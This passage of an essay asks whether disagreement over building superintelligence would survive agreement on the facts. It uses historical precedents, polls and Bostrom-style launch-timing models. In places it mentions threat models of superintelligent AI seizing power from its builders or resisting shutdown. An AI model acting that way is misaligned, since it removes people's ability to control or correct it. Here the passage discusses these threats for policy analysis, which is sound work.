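MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue, against both claims, that the movement towards liberal values may have been one wave that could easily have gone differently, for example if China had industrialized first or Germany had won the Second World War. Liberal values may also have spread because liberal societies did better economically under industrial conditions, or because countries conformed to make trade easier and war less likely. None of these causes would necessarily continue after superintelligence, when human labour might have no economic value. They might not be producing agreement even now, since countries' answers to the World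 Values Survey have on average moved further apart.

An industrial economy that rewards liberal societies would weaken Huemer's argument from coincidence. He treats each economic explanation as covering a single issue, such as slavery becoming inefficient or women's votes becoming useful. But an economy that needs educated workers who can change jobs might favour several liberal reforms at once. Huemer's observation that rich and secure aristocrats were seldom liberal is a partial reply, since it means wealth alone can't be the cause. Slavery is also hard for the economic explanation to account for, because the cotton mills at the centre of British industry depended on cotton picked by enslaved Americans, which gave many people an industrial interest in keeping slavery.

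The last objection is that the causes of past moral progress may not be enough to bring about the rest. Enslaved people, women and gay people all argued and organized on their own behalf. Chickens and people who don't exist yet can't do this, and engineers might design digital minds that never complain about serving us, even if their servitude is wrong. If protest by the victims drove most past reforms, then Singer was too optimistic about reasoning alone, and the remaining reforms would have to come from reasoning without that protest.

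### Decisions about new technology

The closest precedents for the dispute over superintelligence are decisions about whether anyone should use a new technology at all. In some cases, most people have agreed for decades that nobody should. They might agree because they share a value that using the technology would violate, or because they all think it isn't safe yet. Agreement based on safety could end as soon as the technology improved.

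In March 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a declaration that called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". The vote was 84 in favour and 34 against, with 37 abstentions. Despite the split, states agreed on a good deal. Singapore's delegate said that they still unanimously opposed reproductive cloning, which means bringing a cloned baby to birth. They disagreed about therapeutic cloning, in which scientists make a cloned embryo to obtain stem cells for research or treatment. Britain, China and India, among others, voted against the text because it could be taken to ban both. Norway, which banned both at home, voted against it because it lacked consensus.

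Even the states that agreed about reproductive cloning had different reasons. India's delegate cited its doubtful safety, success and usefulness as well as its ethics, and France's warned of dangerous experiments. Supporters of the declaration spoke mainly about human dignity. On therapeutic cloning, Nigeria's delegate objected to sacrificing one life to serve another, while South Africa's said that the research was meant to protect human life. Both appealed to the value of human life but disagreed about whether it covered embryos. JURIST's *UN backs US-supported ban on human cloning* (2005) reports that the United States had worked with anti-abortion groups on the proposal, so the older dispute over abortion helped to divide states that agreed about reproductive cloning.

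The General Assembly had planned a binding treaty against reproductive cloning alone four years earlier. It ended up with a non-binding declaration because some states wouldn't accept a treaty that left therapeutic cloning legal and others wouldn't accept a ban on it. Negotiators who agreed to ban superintelligence could fail in the same way if they disagreed about powerful AI systems that fall just short of it.

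Opposition to reproductive cloning has lasted. In 2026, 86% of Americans told Gallup that cloning humans was morally wrong, although 59% accepted medical research on stem cells from human embryos. People probably have objections besides safety, since scientists have cloned mammals since the 1990s and 64% of Americans still think cloning animals is wrong. But nobody has yet been offered a safe and useful way to clone a child, so we don't know how many people would still object if one existed.

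Scientists have described their objections more precisely for heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that later generations inherit. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *International CRISPR summit ends in human genome editing slow down* (2015), an international group meeting in Washington called for regular reviews and said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until scientists could better assess the risks and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed change. The Statement on Superintelligence set much the same two conditions ten years later.

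A single researcher, He Jiankui, broke the agreement. In 2018 he announced that twins had been born from embryos he had edited. *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework* (National Academies, 2019) recounts that the organizers of the next summit condemned his work. He later went to prison. In May 2025 three organizations for cell and gene therapy, including ISCT, called for a ten-year moratorium. They cited the lack of evidence that the technique is safe, the small number of cases where it would be useful, and the absence of a global ethical consensus (ISCT, 2025). They thought neither of the conditions set at the Washington meeting a decade earlier had been met.

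A moratorium that ends after ten years suits people who mainly worry about safety. Others object for reasons that would still hold if the technique became reliable. The *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* defends existing bans as a way to protect human rights and equality and to prevent a new eugenics. Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, cites new work at Columbia University on editing human embryos and asks for a temporary moratorium. The two groups agree for now, but better results could end their agreement, as the tests ended Leo and Mira's agreement not to build.

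Nuclear weapons differ from cloning and genome editing because nobody expected them to become safe. In October 1949 the US Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Most of them thought the United States should never build one, while Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted it to invite other countries to join a pledge against the weapon. Although the advisers had converged on opposing the programme, President Truman ordered work to go ahead three months later, largely because the Soviet Union might build the bomb first. The United States tested its first in 1952, and the Soviet Union soon had its own.

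States have had more success in limiting nuclear weapons than in rejecting them. A treaty in force since 1970 commits most countries not to acquire them, and no country has used one in war since 1945. Historians and political scientists disagree about whether this restraint comes from a moral taboo or from fear of retaliation. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty that bans the weapons, but no nuclear-armed state joined the negotiations. If governments agreed that the weapons were too terrible to exist, we would expect at least one nuclear power to have taken part.

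### Why some disputes settled

These cases are too few and too different to prove why some disputes end and others last. But the disputes that moved furthest towards agreement share a few features that the disputes over abortion and the treatment of animals lack.

In some moral controversies, the people who suffered could speak for themselves. Equiano could describe slavery to British readers, and gay people could tell their families what marriage would mean to them. Fetuses and chickens cannot speak, so campaigners have to persuade others that they count at all. The superintelligence question falls between these cases. People alive today can object to being put at risk, and many do. Future people, whose existence might depend on the outcome, cannot object, and those who hold a person-affecting view will doubt that anyone would be worse off if these people never existed.

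Disputes also settle more easily when changing sides requires little sacrifice. Someone who comes to accept same-sex marriage gives up very little, but someone who decides that eating meat is wrong has to change what they eat. When people stood to lose a lot by conceding, money sometimes helped, as when Britain paid slave owners £20 million in compensation. Both sides of the superintelligence dispute would lose a lot by giving way. An eighty-year-old who accepts a long delay may lose the years she hoped to gain, and nobody can compensate her after her death.

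Party loyalty seems to have prolonged the abortion dispute and partly reversed the change on same-sex marriage. Superintelligence doesn't yet divide people by party, since the call for a ban has drawn support from very different groups. This gives some hope that people will still listen to arguments from both sides. But if one party adopts the cause, views may become more partisan, as they did on abortion after the 1970s.

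Other features of past disputes made disagreement easier to live with. Thirteen American states ban abortion almost entirely while others allow it, and countries have different laws on therapeutic cloning. Nobody can build superintelligence for one country and keep its risks there. Abolition also had nearly two centuries to spread to every country, during which many defenders of slavery died and their grandchildren grew up with other views. People deciding about superintelligence may have only years, and people who expect to die soon are one of the parties to the dispute.

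Britain could enforce its opposition to the slave trade partly because giving up the trade didn't weaken its navy. A country that gave up superintelligence might lose the means to stop others from building it, if the first system gave its owner a decisive military advantage. Truman faced a similar problem in 1950, when he was deciding whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. Unless countries can check that their rivals have stopped too, even leaders who sincerely agreed that nobody should build superintelligence would have a reason to build it.

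## Sorting the superintelligence dispute into factual and moral disagreements

States that opposed reproductive cloning had different reasons, and they disagreed when they had to decide what else to ban. Opponents of superintelligence also have different reasons. Some expect it to kill everyone, while others would object even if it were harmless. To see which disagreements reflection might end, we can compare two positions at a time and ask whether their supporters would still disagree if they were certain of the same facts.

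### What each side wants

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence built with current methods would almost certainly pursue something other than human welfare, and would use up what people need to live. Engineers train a modern AI system until it performs well instead of writing its goals line by line, and nobody can yet check what goals the training has given it. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree to halt the development of superintelligence worldwide and to monitor the computer chips needed to build it.

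Despite its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts human extinction only from superintelligence built with something like present methods and knowledge. Yudkowsky designed coherent extrapolated volition for a superintelligence that he hoped someone would one day build. He and Soares want to wait, perhaps for decades, until people know how to build one safely.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 also calls for a prohibition that ends only when there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and when the project has "strong public buy-in". Both conditions must hold, so a system that every scientist thought safe would stay illegal if the public opposed it. The statement does not specify how much support counts as "broad" or "strong", or whether the public means one country's voters or everyone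 on Earth.

The signatories may stop agreeing if scientists meet the first condition. In comments that Hardin collected, the AI researcher Stuart Russell says the statement is not a ban in the usual sense but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, discusses how to advance safely towards superintelligence. But the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls creating such machines immoral as well as dangerous. If there were a safe method and public support, Russell and Bengio would presumably accept the project, but Moore might not. The statement's introduction, which appears in the online post *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, mentions lost dignity and economic obsolescence as well as extinction, and a system that never hurt anyone could still leave people with no useful work.

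Some people want a permanent ban. The actor Stephen Fry, who also signed, says that superintelligence would by definition be a power we could neither understand nor control. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would stop work on advanced AI until a new federal regulator set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the ban covers systems that can surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. It might therefore not cover a system that reliably let people switch it off.

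Fry wants a permanent ban because he believes nobody could ever control a superintelligence, which is a factual claim. If he is right, the statement's first condition will never be met, and those who want to wait until it is met will never support building one. If he is wrong, he loses this reason for refusing. He and they would therefore give the same answer once they agreed on the facts.

Supporters of building superintelligence soon point to the people who will die while it is delayed. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. He was writing about AI in general, and he dismisses the idea that it might wipe out humanity. Nick Bostrom takes that risk seriously but thinks the gains to people now alive can often justify taking it. Proof that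 the risk is high ought to change Andreessen's mind, but it might not change Bostrom's.

Daniel Faggella, an American writer on AI, hopes for what he calls a worthy successor, a machine intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life in their place. It would have to be conscious and keep developing new powers. He thinks companies racing one another are unlikely to produce such a machine, so he doesn't want just any superintelligence built quickly.

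Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues for the opposite future in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He wants governments to stop companies from combining high intelligence, general ability and autonomy in one system, and he wants engineers to build powerful tools that people control. His case rests partly on a prediction that superintelligent agents would take power from whoever built them. But someone could reject this prediction and still want humans to stay in charge. Fin Moorhouse calls this outlook "humanity forever" in *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. People who hold it might find a future run by AI successors empty, even if the successors thought hard about morality and did nothing that humans find offensive.

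Religious writers often start from the belief that God gave humans a special place in creation. In *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), two Vatican departments describe AI as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it, and warn that putting a human artifact in God's place would be idolatry. A group of evangelical leaders declared in 2019 that no technology should usurp the stewardship God entrusted to humanity alone. But believers differ. Walter Kim, another evangelical who signed the statement, objects to racing towards superintelligence without clear moral limits, which suggests he might accept it with such limits. The Mormon Transhumanist Association regards science as one of the means God has given people to become immortal.

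### Giving both sides the same facts

Almost everyone would agree on whether to build superintelligence if the facts were extreme enough. If people were certain that it would kill everyone and leave nothing of value behind, even those who now want it soon would oppose building it, since the people they hope to save would die. Faggella would also oppose it, because the machine would not be a worthy successor. If people were certain that it would be safe, obedient and able to cure most diseases, both those who now want to wait and those who want to hurry could support building it. Aguirre's allies and some believers could still object.

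The table leaves out people who want a permanent ban only because they think control is impossible, since they would side with those who want to wait.

| Positions | Factual points | Moral points | Would they differ if sure of the same facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until safe / build soon | Chance of catastrophe, speed of safety progress, size of the benefits | Weight of future people, consent to risk | Yes, unless the risk is very high or close to zero |
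| Wait until safe / welcome successors | Whether AI can be conscious, whether anyone can build a worthy successor | Worth of non-human successors, consent to being replaced | Not about racing now, but probably about what to build later |
| Wait until safe / keep the future human | Whether people could keep control | Whether human rule matters for its own sake | Only if a safe system became possible |
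| Wait until safe / religious objection | Whether people could keep control, what God intends | Whether some powers are not for humans to create | Only if a safe system became possible |
| Build soon / welcome successors | Benefits to people now alive, whether AI can be conscious | Whether living people matter more than successors | Yes, if the best system for one group is not the best for the other |
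| Build soon / keep the future human | Whether simpler tools could bring the same cures | Whether longer lives are worth a less human future | Yes, unless tools would do |
| Build soon / religious objection | Whether simpler tools could bring the same cures, whether there is an afterlife | Whether death gives life part of its meaning | Yes, unless tools would do |
| Welcome successors / keep the future human | Whether AI can be conscious | Worth of non-human successors | Yes, unless AI cannot be conscious |
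| Welcome successors / religious objection | Whether AI can be conscious, what God intends | Whether humans have a unique worth | Probably, unless they came to share a view about God |
| Keep the future human / religious objection | What God intends | Why human life has its meaning | Rarely about superintelligence, perhaps about enhancing humans |

The dispute between waiting and building soon contains the most factual questions that research could settle. One is whether people need superintelligence to get the benefits. Moore, Aguirre and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt all say they want AI tools that help cure diseases. If such tools would deliver nearly the same cures nearly as quickly, supporters of building soon would lose most of their reason to accept a risk of extinction. If curing ageing required a superintelligence, opponents would have to admit that people would die because of the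 delay.

New facts could also widen the disagreement. Suppose everyone learned that safety research had stalled, so that the risk would be as high in fifty years as it is now. A person who cares mainly about future generations would see a reason never to build. A person who cares mainly about those now alive might see a reason to build at once, because people would die during a delay that did nothing to reduce the risk.

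People with similar aims can still disagree about when to pause. A contributor to the thread with Moorhouse wants an international pause now, partly to give people time to improve the moral reasoning of AI systems before anyone relies on it. Another would rather pause in two years, when AI could help with the work, and guesses that a pause might then achieve ten times as much. Their dispute seems mostly factual, though they may also care differently about what happens if governments miss the later chance.

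People who make different choices about working at an AI company can easily seem to disagree morally when they disagree about facts. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Common Dreams reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads part of Anthropic's safety research, endorsed the warning and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%. Hubinger was still working there. He may tolerate more risk than Coxon does, or he may simply think that he can reduce it more from inside.

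Objections about consent are harder to sort into factual and moral disagreements. *The perpetual technological cage*, an online essay, explains that its author signed the statement because everyone will share the risks of superintelligence but, without a global consensus, not everyone will share the gains. This objection would weaken if we knew that the gains would reach everyone. Aguirre objects instead that the companies have never asked humanity's permission, which a guarantee of equal shares would not address. Someone who thinks that large expected gains can justify imposing a risk would still disagree with him even if both knew everything about the gains.

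Learning whether AI systems could be conscious might settle the dispute over successors, but only if the answer were no. If they could not be, Faggella would have no worthy successor to hope for, and he and Aguirre could both support human control. If they could be, Aguirre's allies could accept that the successors had rich experiences and still think that a universe without humans had lost what mattered most. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness in machines, so both sides will probably have to decide without knowing.

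Religious disagreements are also partly factual, since whether God exists and gave humans a special task is not itself a moral question. Someone with full information would know the answer, and idealized reflection might then end these disputes. But research is unlikely to settle them before people have to decide about superintelligence, so believers and unbelievers will have to find a decision both can accept, as people with different values would. They may find one easily while superintelligence is dangerous, because the Vatican's concerns and Russell's both count against a race to build it.

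### What the public tells pollsters

Opinion polls show where reflection on superintelligence would start, though not where it would lead. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports an online survey of 2,000 American adults that the communications firm Bryson Gillette ran for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read that "superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. Then 64% said that companies should never develop it, or should do so only after confirming that people could control it and make it safe. This includes the 30% of all respondents who chose never.

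The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who gave the most permissive answer. Bryson Gillette puts the share "bought in" to superhuman AI under current conditions at 16%, because its count includes people who would leave development to normal business.

Public Citizen, a consumer group, reports that 17% chose "never" for "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled specialists. Some people therefore object to superhuman AI in particular, perhaps because they think it more dangerous or because they don't want anything to surpass humans. Opinions about living longer also differ. For expert-level AI, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to build it and 8% thought it was a bad one. For superhuman AI, 58% thought "ending disease, aging, and death" was a good reason and 22%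 thought it was a bad one. Since both the system and the benefit changed between the questions, we can't tell how many people reject a much longer life.

In September 2026, as Coxon's resignation and several leading executives' calls for a slower pace made news, Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that respondents could say that AI is good enough now and developers should pause to reduce the risks, or that developers should continue because the benefits are significant. It puts support for a pause at between 45% in Germany and 51% in Britain. According to Irtafax (2026), between 31% and 40% wanted development to continue. Opinion was divided in much the same way in all six countries, but people within each country still disagreed.

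Americans in the poll who feared AI did not always support a pause. Blaze News, a conservative outlet, reports that 17% of the 2,064 Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These groups total 63%, but only 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% of the sample saw a moderate or greater risk of extinction and still did not choose one. Some of them may accept that risk for the benefits or to compete with China, which would be a difference in values. Others may call a one-in-a-thousand chance "moderate", or may not have connected their two answers.

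### How wording moves the answer

Pollsters who seem to be asking about the same thing can get very different results. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* describes a summer 2025 survey in which the company told 1,509 Americans that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause and asked whether they supported it. Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar bill in September 2026. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, Americans chose among four speeds of development, and El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* gives the shares for the two faster ones.

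| Poll of Americans | What people could choose | Stop or pause | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | For or against a temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations exist | 67% | 16% against, 17% not sure |
| Data for Progress, via Common Dreams, September 2026 | For or against a bill that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% | 25% against |
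| Public First, via Blaze News, September 2026 | Pause because AI is good enough, or continue for its benefits | 48% | 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop until someone can evaluate safety, slow down, keep the present pace, or speed up | 30% | 47% slow down, 14% keep the pace, 5% speed up |

Support for stopping or pausing ranged from 30% to 68% across polls in a single month. Part of the gap arises because Data for Progress asked about banning superintelligence, while Quinnipiac asked about the pace of powerful AI in general. The samples also differed, but the answer choices probably explain a good deal of the difference. People who would accept a pause if the only alternative were opposing it can choose a slowdown when a poll offers one. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov poll of 2,051 American adults conducted on 16–18 September,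 most people likewise wanted to slow AI development, and very few wanted to stop it completely.

The Data for Progress question also combined two proposals, a temporary pause and a permanent ban, so someone who wanted only the pause had to accept or reject both. We therefore can't read the 68% as the share of voters who would never allow superintelligence. When Bryson Gillette let respondents choose to wait for proof of safety, only 30% chose "never". *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a later Bryson Gillette survey of 1,000 registered voters, in which 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI. That question doesn't separate opposition to superintelligence from distrust of companies.

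Other poll questions are worded so that one answer is hard to reject. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to AI, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Andreessen's admirers and Aguirre's could both consider their own approach careful. In May, Fox News (2026) asked a more specific question, whether the United States should coordinate its AI rules with other countries or act alone, and voters split 51% to 49%.

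Questions about speed give steadier results, perhaps because they don't commit anyone to a policy. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a February survey, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 16% weren't sure. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published in October, in which 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", leaving almost nobody undecided. Pew's respondents could say they weren't sure, and far fewer of them called the pace right or too slow, so some of the satisfaction with the present pace in the AP-NORC poll may come from people with no firm view.

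Party loyalty may also be starting to matter. In a poll by YouGov (2026) in late May and early June, 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the October poll, only about half of Republicans and about three-quarters of Democrats said so. Between the two polls, President Trump rejected calls to slow down. Different pollsters asked different questions, so the polls can't establish that he changed anyone's mind, but Republican support for same-sex marriage also fell when party leaders pushed back.

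### Why a poll is not a considered view

Most people answering these questions have not studied them. About half of the Americans in Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey had thought often about AI's long-term effects. Those who knew most about what AI could already do were the most worried. In the best-informed group, 79% thought possible human extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% in the least informed. This gap may not show that information makes people more cautious, because the quiz that sorted them included questions about whether AI can deceive humans and resist being shut down, so people who had heard about its dangers were bound to score well. Those who described themselves as experts, or used AI every day, were more open than others to unrestricted development, possibly because working with AI every day teaches people different things from reading about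 its failures.

A for-or-against question can also hide why people answer as they do. Stone's *UK AI Compass Report* drew on a survey of 2,911 British adults and five focus groups, and found at least six ways of thinking about AI, each with its own hopes and limits. Two people could both support a pause, one because she fears for her job and the other because he fears for humanity, and a law protecting jobs would satisfy only the first. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that the public in nine European countries wants rules rather than bans. Both the statement's signatories and their opponents could cite that finding as support.

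Pollsters could better separate factual from moral disagreements by asking people to suppose that the facts were different, as Gallup did with the death penalty in 1991. They could ask the 30% who would never allow superhuman AI whether they would change their minds if scientists had proved it safe, and then whether they would if it would also obey the public and share its benefits with everyone. They could ask supporters how likely a catastrophe would have to be before they opposed building it. Some of the answers would be unreliable, as the death penalty answers seem to have been. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, said that even a 5% chance of a bioweapon attack, entrenched authoritarian rule or an economy wrecked by a rogue AI would be too great. A voter could agree with him about the size of the risk and still think it worth taking.

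## Working one case with the same facts and different values

Suppose everyone agreed on the chance that a superintelligence would kill us all, on how fast safety research was reducing that chance, and on what a successful launch would do for medicine. We could then calculate what people with different values would recommend, and any difference between their answers would have to come from their values.

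The four people in this case hold different moral views. Dora holds a person-affecting view and here counts only people now alive. Hugo holds an impersonal view, so he also counts the good lives of everyone who might exist in the future. Like Dora, Ines cares about people now alive, but she gives extra weight to humanity's survival. Karim thinks nobody may impose more than a small risk of death on others without their consent. Philosophers are split on population ethics, so we can't assume that Dora or Hugo would change their view after more thought.

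All four accept a simplified story in which humanity launches superintelligence on a single day. Either the launch fails and everyone dies, or it succeeds and everyone stops ageing.

### Counting only the people now alive

Dora's method comes from Bostrom, who compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. The patient may die in surgery but will die of the disease without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths.

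His simplest model has only two options, launching now and never launching. Let L0 be the average number of years that people now alive have left without superintelligence, L1 the number they would have after a successful launch, and p the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − p) × L1 is greater than L0, or equivalently if p is below 1 − L0/L1.

He sets L0 at 40 years, roughly the gap between global life expectancy and the median age. For L1 he imagines that medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the rate for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The limit on p is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

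These limits show when launching now is better than never launching. Dora could also launch later, when the risk is lower. In Bostrom's second model, people die at a constant rate of 1/40, or 2.5%, a year until the launch, and the risk falls by a fixed fraction each year. If P(t) is the risk that remains after t years, launching then gives an average person this many more years:

E(t) = 40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + e^(−t/40) × (1 − P(t)) × 1,400

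The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

Suppose the risk that a launch kills everyone is 10% and halves every year. If Dora launches now, an average person has a 90% chance of reaching the long life. If she waits a year, 97.5% of people are still alive and the launch succeeds 95% of the time, so the chance rises to 92.7%. After two years it is again about 92.7%, because the deaths during the second year cancel the gain in safety. The best time to launch is after about 1.6 years. Now suppose the risk is 50% and falls by only a hundredth of its current level each year. Launching now gives people a 50% chance, and waiting a year gives them 97.5% × 50.5%, or 49.3%. Dora would launch at once, despite the 50% risk of killing everyone.

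Calculus shows that, in general, Dora should launch as soon as the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). Here m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is −ln(1 − g), where g is the fraction of the remaining risk that safety research removes each year. This threshold is 3.4% if the risk halves every year and 69% if it falls by 1% a year.

Both very fast and very slow progress therefore favour an early launch. At a starting risk of 50%, Bostrom finds that people should wait 1.7 years if the risk falls by 90% a year, 9.4 years if it falls by 10%, and not at all if it falls by 1%. The wait reaches decades only when the risk is very high and falls slowly. His table wrongly lists 14.3 years for a 95% risk falling by 1% a year, when his formula gives 31.4.

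He also considers people who value later years less just for being later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. The 1,400 years then shrink to the equivalent of 33, and the ordinary 40 years to 18. A successful launch is now worth less than twice an ordinary life, instead of 35 times as much, so the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching drops from 97% to 44%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, Dora would now wait 29 years. Caring less about the future makes her more cautious because most of what she could gain is centuries away.

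Discounting has the opposite effect if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, since an impatient person wants the better life sooner. If that life were twice as good, Dora would launch at once, even with the 3% discount. She would wait again, for 4.4 years, if each extra year of life also mattered a little less than the one before. Many people seem to value long lives this way, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

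### Counting everyone who might ever live

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argues that someone like Hugo should put avoiding extinction ahead of speed. Even on Bostrom's most cautious estimate, each second of delay in settling our part of the universe loses more than ten trillion possible human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of what is possible, while extinction wastes all of it.

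Suppose a launch today gives humanity a chance s of surviving, and a delay of T years raises this chance by d. If the future would last H years after a successful launch today, launching now gives an expected sH years and waiting gives (s + d)(H − T). Waiting is better if T is less than dH/(s + d). With s = 0.8, d = 0.01 and H = 1 billion, Hugo should accept a delay of up to 12 million years for one percentage point of safety. Bostrom likewise estimates that one point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

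Hugo would not wait that long if safety kept improving, because later years would add almost no safety. If the risk started at 1% and halved every year, he would launch after about 23 years, when it had fallen to one in 700 million. If it fell by 1% of its current level each year, he would wait more than 1,100 years.

But these figures assume that humanity is safe while it waits. Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy it first, and a successful superintelligence might prevent both. Suppose such dangers give humanity a 0.1% chance of extinction each year until the launch. Hugo should then launch when the risk has fallen to b/(b + r), where b is that yearly chance. This threshold is 0.14% if the risk halves every year and 9% if it falls by 1% a year. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) also weighed the risk of launching against the risk of waiting, and was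 surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent.

Hugo's rule has almost the same form as Dora's. In each year of delay, about 2.5% of the people Dora counts die of ordinary causes, while Hugo faces a 0.1% chance of losing everything he counts. He is therefore much more patient than Dora, but not infinitely so, and his patience depends on how dangerous wars and pandemics are. Binder adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger gambles than humanity as a whole.

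Bostrom reaches such different conclusions in his two papers largely because he counts different people in each. In the earlier one, he already said that someone who cared only about existing people would have to balance safety against the risk that those people would die of old age first.

### Weighing survival and asking for consent

Ines adds the survival of humanity to Dora's sum. She values it at 14,000 more years of life for each person now alive, ten times what that person could gain from the launch. The number is only an illustration, since nobody knows how to derive the right one. Like Hugo, she puts the yearly danger from other causes at 0.1%.

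Karim's objection is different. He asks who has the right to take the gamble. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who comes to a drawbridge that is opening and asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing them all. Häggström points out that AI companies, unlike the driver, have hardly asked anyone.

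He doesn't think each person should have a veto, because one refusal would then stop any project that affects many people. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In *Full speed ahead!*, a 2026 reply to Bostrom's paper, Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

Consent can't be necessary for every risk, because even crossing a street has some tiny chance of setting off a disaster. Karim therefore needs a threshold below which consent isn't required. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would not halt AI over an extinction risk below 2%, and proposed calling each person's limit their "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new AI system. At 2% per system, the chance of extinction would pass 50% after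 35 releases. Karim's limit covers the whole project, and we can set it at 0.1%, slightly more than a healthy 20-year-old's chance of dying in a given year. We also assume that nobody has yet consented to a higher risk.

### The verdicts

In the table, "fast" means the risk halves every year and "slow" means it falls by 1% of its current level each year. Dora doesn't discount later years. Each entry is how long that person would wait before launching.

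| Risk today | Safety progress | Dora (people now alive) | Ines (extra weight on survival) | Hugo (all future people) | Karim (limit on imposed risk) | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Fast | Launch now | 1.2 years | 2.8 years | 3.3 years | Split, but only by about three years |
| 10% | Fast | 1.6 years | 4.6 years | 6.1 years | 6.6 years | Agree to wait at least 1.6 years |
| 50% | Fast | 3.9 years | 6.9 years | 8.4 years | 9.0 years | Agree to wait at least 3.9 years |
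| 1% | Slow | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 229 years | All but Karim agree to launch |
| 10% | Slow | Launch now | Launch now | 10 years | 458 years | Split |
| 50% | Slow | Launch now | 166 years | 170 years | 618 years | Split by more than a century |

When the risk is high and falling fast, all four would refuse to launch today. Dora would wait because the risk removed in each of the first few years far outweighs the ordinary deaths during that year. At a 50% risk, she and Karim would support the same moratorium for almost four years and then disagree about the next five. People could write a treaty covering the years on which the two agree without settling anything about future generations.

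When the risk is 1% and falling slowly, waiting a year lowers it by only 0.01 percentage points. Even Hugo thinks that reduction isn't worth another year of exposure to war and pandemics. Karim still objects, but he would stop if a solid majority of humanity accepted the risk.

More facts would not remove the disagreement in the last row, since all four already accept the same ones. Dora launches because progress is too slow to help the people she cares about. Hugo and Ines wait because a fifty-fifty gamble with humanity's whole future can become much safer in 170 years, though nearly everyone now alive would die in the meantime. Ines waits only because she puts a large weight on survival. If she valued it at 1,400 years per person instead of 14,000, she would launch at once, like Dora.

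Discounting at 3% a year would increase Dora's wait in this row to 29 years, so all four would agree not to launch for a generation. Her other verdicts would change by a month at most.

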